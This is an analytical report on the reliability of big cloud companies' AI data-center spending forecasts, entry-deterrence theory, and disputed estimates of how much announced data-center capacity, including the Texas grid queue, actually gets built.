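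Under U.S. accounting rules, a lease is usually a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and many companies set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25. Microsoft would have counted such a lease as capital spending before the change and might not afterward, even though the rent is the same. Its commitments on leases that had not yet begun grew from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion, according to Rivkin, so its obligations were rising while its forecast fell.

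Microsoft cut its forecast by another $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. This delay accounted for only a quarter of the total reduction since April.

Meta also has projects that are mostly outside its spending forecast. It owns 20% of data-center ventures in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its share of the investment is about $8 billion, but it will also pay rent on the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029, which will help repay the other investors.

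### Why these forecasts are more reliable than most announcements

The companies forecast their spending only a short way ahead. When Microsoft announced its $80 billion in January 2025, the fiscal year was already half over, as Techzine's *Microsoft commits 80 billion to build AI datacenters* pointed out. A company usually knows which buildings will be under construction in the next 12 months, but it knows much less about the later years of a four-year pledge, such as the $500 billion for Stargate. In October 2026 Amazon said only that it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said only that its spending would "increase significantly".

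The large cloud companies have also placed many of their orders by the time they publish a forecast. At the end of June 2025, Microsoft had $26.9 billion of construction commitments and $103.9 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for data centers, due within a year, for a total of $130.8 billion. Its capital spending over the following year was more than $145 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. The commitments were equal to about 90% of that spending, though some of the purchase commitments were probably for running costs.

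Some orders are firmer than others. Microsoft's include take-or-pay contracts, but Amazon can generally cancel its open purchase orders in full or in part. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its spending forecast for the year, but these commitments cover several years and include energy and inventory.

The four companies could also pay for their 2025 spending themselves. Alphabet reported in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that its operations brought in $164.7 billion in 2025, 1.8 times its capital spending. OpenAI, by contrast, had to raise money from investors, and its landlord in Ohio needed a guarantee from Nvidia.

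This advantage has shrunk quickly. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion for the 12 months to March 2026, from $25.9 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald, who thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. They would have to borrow much more to do that, so their next forecasts will depend more on lenders than their forecasts for 2025 did.

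Securities law protects these forecasts like any others, and Alphabet (2026) and Meta (2026) both label theirs as forward-looking. The companies must still report what they spent, so if Alphabet had forecast $180 billion and spent $90 billion, investors would have known within weeks of the end of the year.

### Why spending more does not mean delivering on time

Alphabet spent 22% more in 2025 than it had originally forecast and still did not have enough computing capacity. In February 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he expected to go through the year "in a supply-constrained way". He said the capacity available in 2026 depended on investments from earlier years, and that suppliers' lead times were growing. Much of what a company spends in a given year therefore pays for computing that customers cannot use until later.

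A company can also overspend because prices rise. At Epoch AI's prices, a 25% rise in the cost of servers and networking would add $6.5 billion, or 17%, to the cost of a gigawatt without adding any capacity. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned investors that component prices, supply and the timing of payments could change the reported figure.

Investors therefore need to know why a forecast changed. When Alphabet raised its forecast in July 2026, Ashkenazi said the main reason was "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity", Webull reported, so the higher spending reflected faster construction. Microsoft's cut in October reflected slower delivery by its suppliers, but a reader who saw only the lower number might have thought Microsoft needed less computing.

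Some direct evidence indicates that the money is producing data centers. Microsoft and Amazon each reported adding at least a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). But these company-wide totals do not show whether each site opened on schedule.

### How building capacity can keep competitors out

A large spending plan might also discourage competitors. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Michael Spence showed how an established company could protect its market by building more capacity than it needed. If a competitor entered, the company could use the spare capacity to produce more and push the price below the newcomer's costs.

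In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit examined whether a company that threatens to produce more and cut prices if a competitor enters would really do so once the competitor had arrived. Cutting prices hurts the company too, so the threat is believable only if producing more would then be its most profitable choice. Money it has already spent and cannot recover makes that more likely, because the company then only has to cover its running costs.

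Suppose an AI chip costs $1 an hour to run, and its owner must earn another $2 an hour to recover the cost of the chip and its building. Customers will pay $4 an hour if one company serves the market but only $2 if two do. A company that has already built its data center would keep operating at the lower price, because it still earns $1 an hour above its running costs. A competitor that has not built yet would need $3 an hour to break even, so it stays out.

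Now suppose the first company has only announced its data center. If the competitor builds first, the first company would face a $3 cost and a $2 price, and it would drop its plan. The competitor can therefore ignore the announcement. The threat also fails if the first company has built but could sell everything for what it paid, because selling would be better than earning $1 an hour on equipment that cost $2.

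This makes chips a weaker deterrent than buildings and power lines. While chips are scarce, an owner can resell them or use them elsewhere, but a half-finished substation has little value outside the project. Deterrence also requires new capacity to push prices down, which is unlikely while customers are waiting for computing capacity.

### What happened to announced paper mills

*Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) tested how companies respond to competitors' announcements, using planned expansions in eleven North American pulp and paper industries. It estimated how the odds that a company would abandon an expansion changed with the company's market share, the growth in demand and the number of unexpected projects that competitors announced the following year.

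The table converts some of Christensen and Caves' supplementary estimates into probabilities of abandonment for a project whose chance of being abandoned would otherwise be 20%.

| Change | Effect on the odds | New chance of abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement has no date | About 31 times as high | 88% |
| Competitors announce one more unexpected project | 25% higher | 24% |
| They announce it in the same region | 63% higher | 29% |
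| The company's market share is one percentage point larger | 14% lower | 18% |

Competitors' announcements led some companies to abandon planned projects, but only in industries with many competitors. In industries dominated by a few large companies, an unexpected announcement made the others more likely to finish their own projects. This may be because a large company has more to lose by letting a known competitor take the growth in the market.

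Small companies announced more than their share of new projects and abandoned more of them, partly because they more often planned mills on new sites, which involve more uncertainty than adding a machine to an existing mill. Christensen and Caves also tested six measures of a company's record of finishing what it announced, and none reliably predicted whether it would finish the next project.

The paper industry is an imperfect guide to AI because demand for paper grew much more slowly and paper prices fell quickly when mills had spare capacity. Still, several AI cases fit the pattern. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had no end date and never became a contract. Fluidstack, a small developer planning new sites, left two French projects. The four large companies are established businesses whose forecasts have a deadline, and they have mostly kept to them.

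### Whether the companies were responding to each other

Microsoft published its $80 billion spending figure on January 3, 2025, more than two weeks before the Stargate announcement, so it could not have been responding to Stargate. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had already told investors in October 2024 that spending would keep rising.

Meta is more likely to have reacted to Stargate. On January 24, three days after the Stargate announcement and five days before Meta's quarterly results were due, Mark Zuckerberg said that the company would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, at least 53% more than in 2024. Stargate may well have influenced when he spoke, but it is much less likely to have determined the budget. Three days is too short to plan an increase of more than $20 billion, and Meta had announced a very large data center in Louisiana the month before.

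Alphabet and Amazon gave their 2025 spending forecasts with their results in the first week of February. Large American companies report at about the same time each quarter, so their forecasts appear within days of each other whether or not they are reacting to one another.

The same thing happened in 2026, when Meta gave its forecast on January 28, Alphabet on February 4 and Amazon on February 5. Alphabet forecast up to $185 billion, while analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* compared Amazon's figure with Google's from the day before. Amazon could not have planned $200 billion of spending overnight, but it could have chosen a higher figure from a range it was already considering.

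In July Alphabet raised the top of its spending forecast to $205 billion, above Amazon's forecast. When Amazon reported later, it raised its own forecast to $220 billion. Amazon appears to have imitated Alphabet, but both companies would also have raised their forecasts if they had more customers than they could serve.

There is good evidence of demand for the cloud companies' computing capacity. In February Alphabet reported that its cloud customers had committed to $240 billion of future purchases, up 55% in three months. Quartz (2026) reported that commitments from Microsoft's customers had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion by July. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the latest quarter's growth came from customers other than the leading AI laboratories. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was "monetizing capacity as fast as we can install it", according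 to CIO Dive.

But the companies share some of the same customers, so their demand figures are not independent evidence. Anthropic alone owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion. If its growth stalled, all three could turn out to have overestimated demand at the same time.

Shared demand explains Meta's spending less well. Meta attributed the increase in its 2026 forecast to its AI laboratory and its core business, not to orders from cloud customers. Zuckerberg's view that building too slowly is riskier than overspending suggests he was worried about falling behind other AI companies, which would give him a reason to match their spending.

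The idea that raising a forecast deters rivals has the least support. If deterrence had worked among these four companies, at least one should have scaled back after another raised its forecast. But Microsoft's cuts came from an accounting change and late deliveries, and the other three raised their forecasts between January and July. Christensen and Caves' results for concentrated industries would suggest the same pattern.

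Large orders can still hurt competitors even if they don't frighten them. If Alphabet reserves turbines, memory and chip-making capacity for several years, other buyers may have to wait longer or pay more. Smaller cloud companies would probably suffer most, because suppliers prefer customers who can pay in advance. These effects depend on signed orders, so a company gains little from announcing a budget it does not intend to spend.

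### How investors reacted to higher forecasts

Shares in Oracle and AMD jumped when the companies signed contracts to supply OpenAI. Investors have been less enthusiastic about companies that plan to spend on computing. The table uses reports from Fortune (2026), GeekWire, SiliconANGLE (2026), AllMind AI's *Stock Market Today, July 23* and Rivkin.

| Date in 2026 | News | Share-price move |
|---|---|---|
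| February 4 | Alphabet forecasts $175 billion to $185 billion | Down more than 6% at first, after hours |
| February 5 | Amazon forecasts $200 billion | Down more than 10% after hours |
| April 29 | Microsoft forecasts $190 billion | Little change after hours |
| July 23 | Alphabet raises its forecast to $195 billion to $205 billion | Down 7.1% at the close |
| July 29 | Microsoft lowers its forecast to $175 billion | Up 7.8% after hours |

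The companies published their results alongside the forecasts, so the forecasts do not fully explain these moves. Amazon also missed analysts' profit expectations in February. Microsoft's rise in July probably had little to do with its lower forecast, which left its building plans unchanged. On the same day, it predicted 45% growth in its cloud business, above the 41.4% analysts had expected.

The fall in Alphabet's share price in July is the clearest sign that investors were concerned about spending, because its revenue had grown 24% and its cloud revenue 82%. The fall cut its market value by nearly $300 billion, about 20 times the $15 billion it had added to the midpoint of its spending forecast. Investors were probably reacting to what the increase implied about spending in later years, and to the company's first quarter of negative free cash flow.

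Fortune (2026) reported that by late July Microsoft's shares traded at 19 times expected profits, compared with an average of 27 over the previous decade, and Meta's at 14 times, compared with 20. Brad Warden, a fund manager at Nomura Asset Management, said the companies were "guilty until proven innocent". Their executives did not change their spending plans. In October Alphabet kept its higher forecast and repeated that spending would rise significantly in 2027, and Jassy told investors that Amazon could afford its plan.

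## How much announced data-center capacity gets built

The large cloud companies report their spending every quarter, but outsiders have no comparable record of whether data centers open on time. In 2026 one research firm warned that up to half of the year's new capacity would be late, while another said its forecast had hardly changed. Most of the difference comes from which projects each firm counted.

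### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026 Sightline Climate, which tracks energy and infrastructure projects, counted about 140 data-center projects due to open worldwide that year, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late.

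In April Bloomberg published Sightline's US figures of about 12 GW due and about 5 GW under construction. The construction figure is the same in both versions because most of the work was in the United States, according to Latitude Media. Within days, headlines in other outlets presented the forecast delays as cancellations, which Sightline had not predicted.

SemiAnalysis replied in June that over six months it had changed its forecast for hyperscalers' own North American sites at the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its forecast for space they and others rent from specialist landlords by less than 5%. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline's 12 GW included speculative projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

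Both results can be correct. Suppose companies have announced 12 GW for the year, with 6 GW under construction and 6 GW only on paper, and are building another 4 GW that they haven't announced. None of the paper projects is finished that year, and 0.1 GW of the announced construction is also late. A firm that counts announcements finds that 6.1 GW out of 12 GW is late, or 51%. A firm that had forecast only the 10 GW under construction lowers its forecast by 0.1 GW, or 1%.

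SemiAnalysis makes a stronger case than Sightline about Sightline's list. The list covers only data centers above 50 MW announced since 2024. Large projects can take more than four years, so many of the sites opening in 2026 were probably announced too early to be on it. SemiAnalysis also found from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Sightline's own forecast suggests that its construction count was too low. By that count, about 69% of the 16 GW would be late if no site could go from bare land to operation in ten months, but Sightline predicted that only 30% to 50% would be.

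A list can also overstate what a company promised. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus but planned to open only 50 MW in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that counted the full 1.2 GW as due that year. Measured against those estimates, Cloudburst would appear to have delivered about 4% of its promise even if it opened the 50 MW on time.

But SemiAnalysis's small revisions do not show that companies build most of what they announce. The firm had already moved doubtful projects to 2028 or later, so their failure could not affect its 2026 forecast. A forecast can also stay the same because the forecaster missed a problem, or because good and bad news cancel out. The test will be how much capacity has opened by the end of 2026.

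Both firms sell this kind of data. Sightline Climate (2026) repeated its figures in a press release for a new newsletter and named several large utilities as clients. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors and advertised them throughout its reply. A striking number brings Sightline attention, and SemiAnalysis gains customers if buyers think other estimates are unreliable. Both firms keep their full project data for clients, so the public cannot settle the argument by comparing their project lists.

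Even Sightline's forecast implied a record year. If half of the 16 GW arrived on time, 8 GW would open, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025, itself a record according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Data centers could therefore use much more electricity than the year before despite the delays.

### What other counts measure

Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, studied proposals for sites above 100 MW. Its 2025 study, *Many giant data center projects advance, despite risks*, found that many had moved quickly but that "a similar number" had progressed little or stalled. Robb (2026) covered this finding in *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*, a stronger headline than the finding supports, since a stalled project may restart. Uptime also counted projects rather than gigawatts, so if the stalled ones are larger than average,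 they hold more than half of the capacity.

SynMax, the satellite-analysis firm that questioned progress at Stargate's Texas sites, estimated that about 40% of the projects it examined would miss their dates by more than three months, Tom's Hardware reported. Work was supposed to be under way at these projects, and SynMax checked by comparing satellite images of land clearing and foundations with permits, company statements and interviews. Construction executives blamed a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters, but the companies involved denied that they were behind. The estimate is more worrying than a list of stalled proposals because these projects had land, money and builders.

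Estimates of delays in 2025 also differ. The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) reports that more than half of projects faced delays, while Sightline put the share that slipped at 26%. JLL may be counting shorter delays. Sightline's figure is ambiguous, because Wang applies it to capacity and Latitude Media applies it to 110 projects. The share of capacity and the share of projects would match only if the late projects were of average size.

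The highest failure rate comes from counting projects too young to have finished. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) cites GlobalData, another research firm, which found that work had not started on 526 of the 583 data-center projects announced in 2025, or 90%. The count dates from June 2026, when the newest of these projects were about five months old, and permits, power and construction together usually take two to three years or more. More troubling, GlobalData found that 149 projects from 2023 had still not started, but MEED does not give the total for 2023, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

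Of the 526 projects, GlobalData considered only 31 highly likely to reach construction, 387 moderately likely and 108 unlikely.

Counts of construction vary just as much. *The data center boom* (2025), by the financial data company MSCI, put the capacity under construction worldwide at more than 47 GW in December 2025. That is over nine times Sightline's 5 GW, but MSCI includes sites due in any year. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cited an estimate by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie that developers were actively working on 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity. *Good News* also reported that 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due in 2027 was under construction. That share is similar to Sightline's for 2026, but in April 2026 the developers of the 2027 sites still had time to start building.

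Later reports show more cancellations but not how far the projects had got. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a warning from the firm Currence, but Currence's numbers were the same as Sightline's from February, so they are not new evidence. In October, the Financial Times reported that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The data firm Relae found that community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the planned investment in those 16 projects at $64 billion.

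At Epoch AI's prices, $64 billion would pay for about 1.7 GW of fully equipped data centers, or 5.3 GW without servers and networking. Even the larger figure is less than 3% of the 190 GW on Sightline's worldwide list. SemiAnalysis had argued in June that opposition mostly stops projects that exist only on paper. The Relae figures do not settle whether that is true, but they show that opposition was stopping a growing number of projects before the November elections.

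After those elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned American capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The estimate measures exposure to a change in policy, not expected losses. Construction was still growing in October, when Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the cancellations as real but "not the whole story".

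### The queue for the Texas grid

The least selective list of planned data centers is the queue to connect to the electricity grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, tracks the queue for large connections there. Until 2026, developers only had to fill in an information form to join, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth reports that ERCOT received 225 large connection requests from January to mid-November 2025, compared with 152 in the previous three years combined.

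By December 2025 ERCOT was tracking about 239 GW of requests to connect to the Texas grid. Its chief executive put the total at 410 GW in April 2026, 87% of it for data centers (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). ERCOT (2026) reported about 474 GW as of June, more than five times the grid's record demand of about 85 GW.

Many of the requests are probably duplicates. If a company wants one 1 GW data center and applies for power at five sites, it adds 5 GW to the queue. Even if it builds the data center as planned, only 20% of the capacity it requested gets built. SemiAnalysis classified 311 GW of the April queue, about three quarters, as "phantom" demand.

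Texas tried to discourage speculative applications with Senate Bill 6, a June 2025 law covering users of 75 MW or more. Applicants must prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and accept cuts to their power supply in some circumstances. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative applications began to slow. The queue nevertheless almost doubled between December and June. Its growth may have slowed toward the end, from about 171 GW in the four months to April to 64 GW over the next two or three months.

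The law had had little time to work, since regulators did not expect to finish its rules until late 2026, according to Energy Central. The fee is also too low to separate serious developers from speculative ones. A speculative developer could apply at ten sites for $1 million, which is trivial next to the cost of a large data center.

In June, Texas regulators approved a tougher process for connecting large loads to the grid (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). ERCOT will study projects in groups, starting with "Batch Zero", for which developers must show that they have land and financing. Developers submitted about 205 GW of requests, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). That is less than half of the June queue but more than twice the state's record demand. Some developers may be waiting for a later batch, so the missing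 requests have not necessarily been dropped.

Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of every data center in the queue before ERCOT could approve new connections, the law firm Troutman reported. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that about 300 projects would have to wait until mid-December. ERCOT aimed to file its results on December 10 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). State environmental regulators had already resumed work on data-center permits by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). The audit could remove weak projects, but it has also delayed strong ones, so a delay in 2026 may reflect the audit rather than the developer.

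Ohio Power cut its pipeline of requests from more than 30 GW to 13 GW by setting special terms that require more money from large users, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Some of the developers that left the queue may have applied to another utility. BloombergNEF reviewed policies in 17 markets and found stronger evidence for financial commitments, such as deposits and minimum bills, than for rules requiring proof that a project is ready. It found no evidence yet that Batch Zero had helped.

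### How to compute a fair delivery rate

A fair completion rate compares projects that have had the same chance to finish. An analyst should group projects by announcement year and original promised date, and exclude any whose date has not arrived. Each phase of a large campus should be recorded separately. The analyst then sorts the promised capacity by outcome, keeping the original date and size even if the company later revises them.

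The example below follows five imaginary projects announced in 2024 and due by the end of 2025. An analyst checks them at the end of 2026. All figures are in megawatts.

| Project | Promised | On time | Late | Cut from the plan | Opened by another company | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
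| D | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| E | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The companies opened 40% of the capacity on time and had opened 60% by the end of 2026. Including the project that changed hands, 70% was running by then. From the same data, a journalist could accurately report that 60% of the capacity was late, cut, sold or abandoned, and a trade association that 70% was running. If the analyst also counted 1,000 MW announced in 2026 and due to open in 2028, the share running would fall to 35%, even though none of the new projects had missed a date.

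The rate that matters depends on who is asking. Project D is a success for a town that wanted a data center, as Mount Pleasant did when Microsoft arrived, but a failure for investors in the first developer. Projects that move are harder to classify. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose and file it again where approval is more likely. An analyst who does not connect the two filings will count the same data center as both a failed project and a new one.

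The delivery rate also depends on the date chosen to measure it. The cloud company Nebius and its builder, DataOne, planned to have 100 MW running at a New Jersey site by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that they had about 25 MW by then, a delivery rate of 25%. By January or February 2026 they had finished 50 MW, which raises the rate to 50%. They took 10 or 11 months to build that first 50 MW, which is very fast for the industry but longer than the four months they had planned.

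None of the public counts for 2026 meets all these conditions. GlobalData groups projects by announcement year but not by promised date. Sightline's estimate for 2025 comes closest, because all of the promised dates had passed. It suggests that about three quarters of what was due that year arrived roughly on schedule, or about two thirds if another 10% of projects, which quietly moved their dates, also count as late. Both figures describe data centers close to completion, so they would be far too high for a campus announced last month.

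According to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, ERCOT considered reducing its demand forecast by a similar rate, the share of earlier computing projects that had failed to start using power as expected. It recommended counting the projects that qualify for Batch Zero instead. That was probably wise, since past applicants may not be representative of a queue that has grown so quickly.

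### Which stages predict completion

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest period once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits, and preferably all three. They do not report how often such projects are finished, so this is an expert's rule of thumb. The evidence is stronger for some individual stages than for others.

Control of land is weak evidence on its own that a data center will be built, because large developers hold land in several places and drop the sites that prove difficult. Local permission is much stronger evidence. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments refused seven and blocked four through zoning bans. The developers withdrew the other five.

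A grid agreement is a much better sign. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, compiled from ERCOT's reports, shows that about 9.0 GW of the 410 GW requested had approval to start drawing power, and that ERCOT had observed 3.9 GW in operation. The operating capacity is less than 1% of the requests but 43% of the approved capacity, assuming that all the operating sites are approved. This gap somewhat exaggerates the value of approval, because ERCOT gives it late in the process and most of the other requests were too new to have got that far. But a project without power can fail even when everything else is in place, as Microsoft's departure from Loughton showed.

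Equipment orders are evidence that a developer intends to build, because they are expensive to place. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue, according to SemiAnalysis. On a $1 billion power plant, that would be $100 million to $150 million, at least a thousand times the minimum Texas study fee. Suppliers quote waits of three to five years for one small transformer part, so a developer that has not ordered its transformers is unlikely to open a large site next year. An order is weaker evidence when equipment is scarce, because the manufacturer can pass the place to another buyer and the developer may recover some of its money.

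Lenders usually want a signed tenant, but a tenant may sign only on condition that the developer raises the money. iNews24 reported that Anthropic's $45 billion contract with Nscale could end if Nscale fails to finance its West Virginia data center or delivers it late. A signed tenant is therefore good evidence of demand but does not prove that the developer can pay for the building.

In mid-2025 tenants had leased 73% of the 8 GW of rental capacity under construction in North America, according to BD+C's *Data center market continues record growth* (2025). That suggests developers usually find a tenant before or soon after they start building. It doesn't show what share of projects with a tenant get finished, because it leaves out those that never broke ground. Projects without a tenant can disappear quickly. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a Texas campus of up to 400 MW, due to start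 opening in early 2026, but was still looking for a developer and a tenant. A year later SemiAnalysis had found no further news of the project.

Construction is the strongest sign that a data center will open, though SynMax's estimates show that it does not guarantee the opening date. A finished shell can be months from use, because installing the power and cooling equipment often takes longer than putting up the walls. Core Scientific, which builds data centers for CoreWeave, had promised 250 MW by the end of 2025, much of it at Denton, Texas. Satellite images from late October showed several buildings there without cooling units, so SemiAnalysis could tell that the company would miss that deadline.

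Other industries also lose many projects before construction. Energy Central reported that by late 2025 developers had withdrawn about 35% of the gas plants proposed to a $9 billion Texas fund for new power stations, partly because turbines were scarce. Those developers were using a familiar technology and had a chance of state support, so losing a third of data-center proposals at the same stage would not be unusual. A missing power plan may be a warning sign for data centers, as a missing date was for the paper mills Christensen and Caves studied. Nearly half of the projects on Sightline's full list had not disclosed how they would get power, compared with about a quarter of those due in 2026.
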